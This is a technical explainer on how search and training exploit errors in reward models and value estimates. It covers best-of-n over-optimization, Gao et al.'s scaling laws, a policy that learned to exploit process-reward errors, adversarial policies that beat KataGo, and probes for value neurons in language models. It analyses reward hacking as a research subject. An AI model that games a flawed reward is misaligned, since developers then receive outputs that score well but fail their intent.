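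Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the PRM's scores predicted whether a solution would end correctly. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the scores are least reliable at early steps and improve as a solution goes on. Their description of this as reliability that "degrades with reasoning depth" could be read as meaning the opposite.

Even perfect value estimates would show some of this pattern. Early in a solution, the outcome still depends on steps the model hasn't written yet, so an accurate estimate of 0.6 will often precede a failure. The lower correlation therefore doesn't prove that the PRM's errors are larger at early steps, but it does mean that early scores are a weaker basis for discarding a solution. Joo and Klabjan use "depth" differently. They assume that each score becomes more reliable as the solution goes on, and show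 that the chance of at least one fatal choice still grows with the number of steps.

The MCTS result is weak evidence about scores for unfinished text, because each simulation continued the solution to its end and passed back only the PRM's score at that point. The evidence against step-by-step guidance comes from the other searches, and from only one pairing of model and PRM. That PRM also did worse on benchmarks unlike its training data.

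### Why more samples can make an answer worse

Best-of-n avoids unfinished text altogether, but its answers can still get worse as n grows. To see how, give each answer a percentile u for its score among all the answers the policy might write. The top percentile among n samples has density n u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n increases. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its percentile up to 0.95, but the top 5% of scores all go to answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth 0. The average true quality of the winner is then

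n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1)

| Samples | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.006 |

Adding samples mostly replaces poor answers with good ones at first, but beyond four samples it mostly helps the program find the flaw. The scores rise throughout, so they can't be used to detect this change.

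Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise and then fall, as here, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because whether quality declines depends on how the scores relate to true quality. They did observe a rise and then a fall in experiments with small reward models trained to imitate a better reward model, whose scores were treated as true quality.

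Huang and colleagues show why a reward model that is accurate on average offers limited protection. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on the policy's ordinary answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at most about

C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the original policy rarely writes the kind of answers the better policy gives. The C/N term falls with N because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other term grows with N because rare answers can have large errors. If a group of answers makes up 1/N of the policy's output, the reward model can overestimate the value of each by ε√N while adding only ε² to the mean squared error. With N samples, the program draws one of these answers on average. For ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the overestimate could be 1, which is the whole range if scores run from 0 to 1.

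Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows as (C/ε)^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about ε√N, so a better proof couldn't remove this term. These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may have no such group of overrated answers.

### Hedging, pessimism and backtracking

Hedging means selecting less aggressively. One version, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and at very high λ it is ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune, a program by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the λ or n at which true quality peaks. In an artificial test, they made the scores misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Once n reached about 50, a well-chosen λ raised average quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n.

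HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a judge that is too expensive to use every time. A developer without these scores can't find the peak. The best setting may also differ for new kinds of prompts.

Pessimism lowers the influence of scores that are likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues' version samples an answer y with probability

π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β)

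where π_ref is the original policy, r̂ is the score and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds c, so the top answer doesn't automatically win. The constant β limits how many times more probable any answer can become, which keeps a rare, overrated answer from taking over. Drawing more samples only brings the program closer to this distribution, so its performance guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. It does need somewhat more samples than best-of-N at its best setting, on the order of 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3). The ideal β also depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

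In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that method too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers, including good ones. They give each answer its own penalty. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. If the network's error on a new answer is large, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score accurately, so the program subtracts a multiple of that error from the answer's score.

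The test ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
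| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N grew. The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. But ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better than the penalty on two of the three benchmarks. Much of the penalty's gain on those two may come from typical answers being right more often, with the reward model adding little or nothing. The method also requires training the extra network and two more network passes per answer, although these passes can run in parallel with the scoring.

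Backtracking deals with small errors that add up over many tokens. In Rohatgi and colleagues' toy problem, where an answer earns a reward if it avoids the letter *c*, suppose the value model overrates every text ending in *a* by 10%. A program that reweights each letter will still avoid *c*, but it will choose *a* over *b* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a text of 10,000 letters, it will write *a* an average of 5,238 times, while a correct sampler would almost never exceed 5,200.

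The VGB algorithm can erase the last token as well as add one. From the current text s, it adds token a with a probability proportional to π_ref(a|s)V̂(sa) and erases the last token of s with a probability proportional to V̂(s). If we multiply each weight by π_ref of the text the move starts from, adding a to s and erasing it again both have weight π_ref(sa)V̂(sa). The algorithm is therefore more likely to move to an overrated text, but also more likely to back out of it. In the long run, each finished answer appears in proportion to its original probability times its final score, and the errors in the values of unfinished texts cancel.

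This result requires an exact final score, so VGB can't correct a faulty reward. VGB is also slow. For an answer of H tokens, the number of steps grows roughly as H³, or as H² in an improved version. Even the improved version would take on the order of 100 million steps for an answer of 10,000 tokens, though treating blocks of text as single steps would reduce this. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB only on small tasks. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the right distribution of lengths better than forward-only sampling, but it was no better at matching the types of test case.

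### Training against an imperfect score

All of these failures occur when a system uses an imperfect score to choose its output while it runs. To tell whether this use is what makes the score exploitable, we also need to know what happens when a policy trains on the same score and then runs without it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and optimized against a less accurate "proxy" reward model, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. Both methods eventually over-optimized the proxy. Measured by KL divergence from the original policy, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n, both at improving true quality and at over-optimizing. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods.

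Reinforcement learning over-optimizes more slowly than best-of-n for each unit of KL divergence, but a long training run can still over-optimize more than any practical best-of-n because it can move further from the original policy. For n samples, the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and only 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and its divergence keeps rising as training continues.

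For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is gone at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. PPO's usual penalty on KL divergence didn't solve the problem. It raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the gold score there.

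Over-optimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy straight from pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods' results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Policies can often raise their scores just by writing longer answers, but correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

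A selector still differs from a trained policy in that it searches for high scores again with every new prompt, including prompts unlike any on which the developers tested it. The trained policy no longer searches, so it won't find new errors in the score when someone asks a new question, though it may keep habits that exploited the score in training. Those habits are harder to correct, because removing them takes more training, whereas a developer can lower a selector's n immediately.

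### Critics that overestimate

Gao and colleagues studied errors in the reward. Training can also exploit errors in the value estimate if it maximizes over that estimate. Q-learning maximizes explicitly, since its target for one state includes the highest Q estimate at the next state.

Suppose every state offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and the Q estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten averages 0.154. Training copies this overestimate, discounted by γ, into the estimate for the previous state, where the next maximum adds to it. If the noise never shrinks, the average overestimate b settles where

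b = γ(b + 0.154), so b = 0.154γ/(1 − γ)

This is about 1.4 at γ = 0.9 and 15 at γ = 0.99, with errors of only 0.1. It is an extreme case, because real errors get smaller as the system tries its actions, but it shows how a small selection effect can build up when estimates are trained on each other. Joo and Klabjan cite a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz on the same effect to explain why guided search favours overrated prefixes.

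Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation bias by keeping two estimates, choosing the action with one and taking its value from the other. If their errors are independent, an action whose value is too high in one estimate is no more likely to have too high a value in the other.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) shows that a policy can exploit errors in a value estimate used only in training. DDPG trains the policy to output actions that its critic rates highly. If the critic wrongly gives a high value to an extreme torque on a robot's joint, training moves the policy towards that torque. The robot will still apply the torque if developers then delete the critic, so by the alteration test the value estimate has no decision-time use.

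If the robot keeps learning from its own actions and falls over when it tries the torque, the poor return lowers the critic's estimate. If it learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour, which is called offline reinforcement learning, nothing corrects the estimate, and the policy can settle on actions that are not in the record. The pessimism that Huang and colleagues apply to language models comes from offline reinforcement learning.

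PPO is less exposed because it doesn't search for actions with high predicted values. The policy has to sample an action before training can reinforce it, and the actual rewards count towards that action's advantage. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors can still favour particular actions, as with the overrated cellar in the maze.

### Errors in the reward and errors in the value estimate

A system that exploits a faulty value estimate doesn't get the reward it predicted, whereas one that exploits a faulty reward gets high reward for results its designers didn't want. Developers can tell the two problems apart by running the policy many times from the same state and comparing the average reward with the estimate. If the estimate is much higher, it is wrong. If the estimate matches the average but people think the results are bad, the reward is faulty.

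| Method | Estimate or score used at decision time? | What the method maximizes | Errors it can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with λ = 1 | No | Reward | Reward |
| DDPG | No | Q estimate | Reward and value |
| Q-learning | Yes | Q estimate | Reward and value |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Yes | Reward model's score | Reward |
| Beam search with a PRM trained to predict success | Yes | PRM's score | Reward and value |

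Most of the evidence on best-of-n concerns reward models that score finished answers. It shows how selection exploits a reward, and supports the claim about value estimates only by analogy, although the statistics of picking a maximum are the same. The beam-search results are more direct evidence because the correct answer determines the reward in mathematics. A PRM that gives a failing solution a high chance of success has therefore made an error of value. Once a solution is finished, no future reward remains to be predicted, so a PRM's score works like a reward model's.

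The same PRM can also serve as either a value estimate or a reward. When it ranks unfinished solutions, its mistakes are errors in a value estimate. DeepSeek's developers instead used PRM scores as a training reward, and the policy learned to exploit errors in that reward.

Trying an action and observing the reward corrects an inflated value estimate, and so does VGB's use of an exact final score. Neither helps when the reward itself is wrong, and a more accurate value estimate can then make matters worse. In the miswired maze, where the closet gives a reward of 1, a robot with poor estimates might miss the closet by luck, while one that chooses by accurate estimates would go straight to it.

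## Does more search protect a Go program from an opponent who exploits its misjudgements?

More search makes a Go program harder to exploit, but it hasn't made any of the programs tested safe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to exploit the misjudgements of KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary, which human amateurs can beat, won every game when KataGo played without search and 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

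An opponent in a game can look for positions that the program overrates and steer play towards them, whereas in best-of-n or beam search an overrated candidate turns up among the samples by chance.

### KataGo and the adversary

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying the last one. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

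KataGo trains its policy head and value head on games against itself, much as AlphaZero does. Researchers measure its search in visits per move, which correspond roughly to simulations. With one visit, KataGo doesn't search and plays from its policy head alone, so by the alteration test its value estimates have no decision-time use. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version of KataGo they used plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

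The adversary's network started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When the adversary searches, it uses its own network and the usual selection rule on its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it samples a move from KataGo's policy network. The search therefore finds moves that work against KataGo, even if a good reply would defeat them. The adversary never needs KataGo's weights or value estimates.

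The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version, and later they raised KataGo's search in stages up to 131,072 visits. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. A version of the adversary from about halfway through training won 94% of its games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

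### Passing too early

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules used here, KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if it could easily capture them. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo passed before capturing these stones, and the adversary then passed and won.

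The value head was as wrong as the policy. In 250 games, it always estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, although KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted that KataGo would win by 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

A little search was enough to stop the exploit. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% at eight visits. A version of the adversary that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy won 88% of games at eight visits but 8% at 16, and the exploit had stopped working by 32. This is probably because the losing line is so short. If KataGo passes and the adversary then passes, the game ends, and the search uses the result under the rules instead of the value head's estimate.

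Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. The first adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a second one, which found a more serious weakness.

### Circular groups

The second adversary starts with a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones with a simple move but plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

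In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary started placing the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might find. Across games, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the loss, often until one move before the capture.

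David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information would keep going round, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to break the ring without changing who was winning or the best move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, and a few channels in a late layer accounted for much of the difference inside the network. This shows that the ring itself causes the error, but it doesn't confirm that the network overcounts liberties.

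Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server.

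### Win rate against search budget

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The restriction on passing applied in the first two rows but not the last two. It made little difference, since the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits without it. The small samples matter more, because they leave wide 95% confidence intervals of about 69% to 91% at one million visits and 57% to 84% at ten million. The adversary clearly did worse than at 4,096 visits, but there are too few games to show a further decline from one million to ten million.

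A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games, the researchers ran many search threads in parallel, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

Part of the decline could reflect the adversary's limits instead of better judgement by KataGo. The adversary had never trained against more than 131,072 visits, and it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching. KataGo might also happen to form fewer rings with more search. To rule out these explanations, an expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000, so more search did improve its judgement of the same positions.

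The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five harder positions, taken from games it had lost at one million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary had learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. In its wins against ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves for an earlier adversary facing 1,600 visits. With about 200 legal moves per turn, there are over 10^18 sequences of eight moves, so the search has to choose which to examine, and it chooses using the same network that misjudges the ring. The network's value estimates for the positions examined before the capture tend to share the error, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

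The adversary's progress during training fits this account. About 40% of the way through, it was capturing large groups that KataGo could have saved until the last moment. These attacks worked well against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The adversary started to beat KataGo's search consistently only later, with longer traps.

### What the attacks say about decision-time use

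KataGo lost every game when it played from its policy alone, which is evidence against the idea that using value estimates to choose moves is what makes a program exploitable. Wang and colleagues mention a similar attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero, in which search also helped the program. The attacker won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

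In the lost games, search led the program to leave the ring undefended because the average value estimates wrongly favoured doing so. But the policy made the same mistake without using a value estimate.

The comparison is confounded because KataGo's policy had learned to imitate searches guided by the same value head. The policy may have learned to neglect rings from those searches, just as AlphaZero's policy can learn an error from earlier value estimates. The policy and value heads also share most of their network, so one faulty representation could cause errors in both.

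Search can also look ahead to a capture or the end of the game, where the error disappears. The early-passing exploit shows how much this can help even when the value head is badly wrong. Some of the protection from search may therefore come from lookahead, despite misleading value estimates.

A cleaner experiment would correct only KataGo's value estimates for positions with rings, leaving its policy and search unchanged. If KataGo then defended its stones, that would show that the value estimates had caused its mistakes during search. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test.

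### Training KataGo to defend itself

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings under attack as the starting point for about 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. The new attack was also more specialized, and its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

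*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continues this contest with later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table gives results for attacks on circular groups.

| Program attacked | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
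| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536) |

The increase from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo's defence got worse, because each row uses a different adversary. At 65,536 visits, the adversary trained against the May 2024 version beat the December 2023 version 35% of the time, while the attack in the table beat it 27% of the time.

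Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training. After KataGo's developer added positions from the attack on the December 2023 version to the training data, that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But the next adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, which was less than 1% of the computing used to train the program it beat, or 9% when the adversary's earlier training is included.

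For the last row, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender and the adversary in alternation, and the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary. After nine rounds, the defender could beat all the earlier adversaries but often lost to the final one. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the network it started from. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could learn from.

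Some of the new attacks worked only against limited search. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary revives a group that had looked dead. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search. Another attack, on the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096.

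The strongest attacks on rings withstood more search. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself. Every defended program needed more than that to beat the strongest adversaries, even though these were weak players apart from the trap they set.

### Would a different network help?

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. If this design caused the weakness, a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch through self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. A new version of the adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Training this adversary, including the original adversary's training, took more than four times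 as much computing as training the program it attacked. But the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the misjudgement. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter a serious attack on a ring of stones, so training may never correct how it evaluates rings.

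Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70.4% to 23.9%. But the test used existing attacks, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well until someone trained a new adversary against it.

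Ju and colleagues trained both networks in this comparison on a million human games instead of self-play. The convolutional network was still vulnerable in most cases, so self-play can't fully explain the weakness. Rings are rare in ordinary human games too, and both kinds of training may include too few of them.

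## Can a language model act on predicted value when it has no value head?

Deleting a value head doesn't change the policy's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Even a policy that never had a value head may contain value information, because tracking whether a solution is going well can help a network predict the text that follows. So even if the alteration test shows that a PPO model doesn't use its value head's output at decision time, a value estimate inside the policy could still affect the next token.

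Researchers have found such information in several language models, and silencing the activations that best predict success can sharply lower accuracy. But they haven't shown that a model compares possible continuations by their predicted value. It helps to separate three claims:

- **Value can be decoded.** An observer can predict from the activations whether the answer will be correct.
- **Value affects behaviour.** Changing the internal estimate, and nothing else, changes what the model writes.
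- **The model compares options by value.** It computes an estimate for each of several continuations and gives more probability to those with higher estimates.

Only the second claim has to be true for a model to use value estimates when choosing actions. For example, a model that rechecks its arithmetic whenever its estimated chance of success falls would be acting on predicted value, even if it never compared options.

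### The policy as an implicit advantage function

The reweighting rule from decoding gives one reason to expect value information in a policy. For the policy π* that best trades value against staying close to its reference, the rule can be rearranged as

log[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] = (Q(a) − β log Z)/β = A(a)/β

Here β log Z acts as the value of the current state, which is the new policy's expected value minus its penalty. Anyone with both policies can therefore recover the advantage of any token from the two probabilities the policies assign to it.

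In the addition example with β = 0.5, reweighting raised the probability of the correct line from 0.57 to 0.84 and lowered that of the wrong line from 0.43 to 0.16. Multiplying the logarithm of each line's ratio of new to old probability by 0.5 gives advantages of about +0.2 and −0.5. These advantages differ by 0.7, as do the original values of 0.9 and 0.2.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method that trains on pairs of answers. They show that for an ideal policy

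β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the TD error with γ = 1. Summing it over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so the difference between their summed log ratios equals the difference between their rewards. DPO trains the policy to make this difference predict which answer people preferred.

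Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level advantages in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The log ratio dropped at the false details and changed little elsewhere, although training had only compared whole summaries. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

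They also tried beam search, keeping the answers with the highest probability under the policy. In the ideal case, this is equivalent to searching for high reward with an accurate value estimate. With five beams, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often, which resembles over-optimization of a learned reward. But beam search can also improve text from models without preference training, so the gain doesn't show that the probabilities contain accurate advantages.

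### Limits of the ideal case

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model is optimal for some reward function, and that its logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, are the best possible Q estimates for that reward. But the same holds for a model that chooses tokens by habit. A maze robot that always turns left is optimal for a reward function that favors turning left, however its controller works. The theorem therefore gives a way to describe a policy, not evidence of how the policy computes its probabilities.

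The probabilities also don't determine how high the values are, because adding the same number to every logit changes the implied Q estimates but not the policy. A policy could always prefer "17 + 25 = 42" to "17 + 25 = 32" without containing any estimate of its chance of reaching the right answer.

The alteration test doesn't help here because changing the log ratio means changing the policy's output. The log ratio compares the running policy with a reference model that isn't running, so the system doesn't compute it when choosing a token.

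Real training may also stop well short of the ideal policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the log-ratio score of another. The change depends on comparisons between individual tokens in the two answers, and pairs of identical tokens have more influence. A score learned this way can therefore depend on an answer's wording as well as its quality.

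### Finding value neurons

Another approach is to look for value information directly in the activations. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) kept the language model fixed and trained probes, which are small networks that predict some quantity from another network's activations. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

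Their value probe takes the hidden state at one layer and outputs a predicted reward. They trained it with TD learning on the model's own answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested its predictions just before the model began its answer, using AUC, the chance that a question the model will get right receives a higher prediction than one it will get wrong. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

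To see how many neurons the probe needed, the researchers ranked its inputs by the total size of their connection weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC stayed roughly stable even when they kept only 1% of the inputs, and they call these remaining inputs value neurons. A few neurons are therefore enough to make the prediction, though the others may carry the same information.

Before the answer began, the probe's average AUC was 0.67 across four small models and two sets of questions. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.52, and using the length of the question gave 0.62. For one model, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets. Part of what the probe detects at this stage may therefore be how hard the question looks. PPO's critics had a similar limitation, since they mostly distinguished easy problems from hard ones. At the end of the answer,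 the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

Value information can also exist before any reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter base Qwen model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. Their overlap figures imply that each trained version shared about 45% of its value neurons with the base model, compared with 1% for neurons chosen at random. The base model had learned to predict text, so a value head can't explain the overlap.

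### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track changes in value, which they call dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. They split each answer into paragraphs and estimated the value at each paragraph break by sampling several new endings. They used the change in value from one break to the next as the TD error, and trained a second probe to predict it from the paragraph's average activations. They used only paragraphs that changed the estimated value by more than 0.3.

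Again, a small set of neurons did about as well as the full set. In examples the researchers chose to illustrate the pattern, one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. But the predictions were far from exact. Their rank correlation with the estimated TD errors averaged 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be a perfect match in order.

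The probe was still useful for selecting text. The model generated four versions of each next paragraph, and a program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. The table gives average accuracy for three models on MATH500.

| How the program chose each paragraph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from four | 66.1% |
| By the log ratio of the trained and base models | 63.5% |
| By the model's own estimate that the paragraph was correct | 67.3% |
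| By the dopamine probe | 72.3% |

The log ratio would equal the advantage, up to the factor β, if training had reached the ideal policy. Here, choosing by the log ratio did slightly worse than choosing at random. On the easier GSM8K problems, it did better than random choice for one of the models (92.8% against 90.7%).

In the search with the dopamine probe, the program that reads the probe uses the value estimates to choose actions. The search shows that the model's activations contain useful information, but not that the model uses this information when it writes without the program.

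### Silencing 1% of the neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters relies on its value neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model normally solved 75.2% of MATH500. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of neurons chosen in other ways, including at random and by a probe trained to predict the next token instead of the reward.

| Neurons silenced | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
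|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| From the next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

To test whether the model depends on its layer 2 value neurons only for reasoning, the researchers silenced them on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

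This difference has other possible explanations. A worked solution is much longer than the name or date that answers a recall question, so a small disturbance at each token has more chances to cause a mistake that makes the answer wrong. Layer 2 was also the layer where silencing did the least harm on MATH500. The same comparison in layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%, would be a stricter test of whether factual recall survives.

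Xu and colleagues say their intervention results are preliminary and do not conclusively show causation. This is mainly because probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and because the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations.

Large activations matter because later layers may use them in ways unrelated to value. Networks such as Qwen rescale the hidden state by its overall size, so removing one very large coordinate also changes the scale of all the others. Large activations could also help explain why related models share value neurons, since models trained from the same base may keep the same large coordinates.

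The researchers partly addressed this by using four earlier methods to identify neurons associated with unusually large or influential activations and weights, then silencing them. In layer 2, accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 65.8% and 76.0%, compared with 37.0% when they silenced value neurons. Large activations alone don't seem to explain the result in that layer, but the researchers checked no other layers and still list the problem as unresolved. They nonetheless conclude that the experiments confirm a specific tie to reward signals, which is a stronger claim than these caveats allow.

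They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, which they say improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report its figures. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear reward, such as open-ended writing.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found signals that resemble TD errors in Llama 3 70B as it learned three tasks from examples in the prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. This finding supports the first claim with a larger model and a different method.

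### Why lower accuracy isn't evidence of comparison

If the maze robot stops finding the exit after someone cuts a wire, the wire may have carried value estimates, but it may also have carried the camera signal. Even if a meter on the wire could predict the robot's success, we wouldn't know which signal the wire carried, because a clear camera picture also predicts success. Similarly, the activations of value neurons could represent the type of problem or the numbers in it, and a probe could use either to predict whether the answer will be right.

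Setting a neuron to zero can also produce a hidden state that never occurs in normal use. Setting it to its average activation would disrupt the hidden state less. Using its activation from a similar type of problem with a different difficulty would come closer to changing only the value information.

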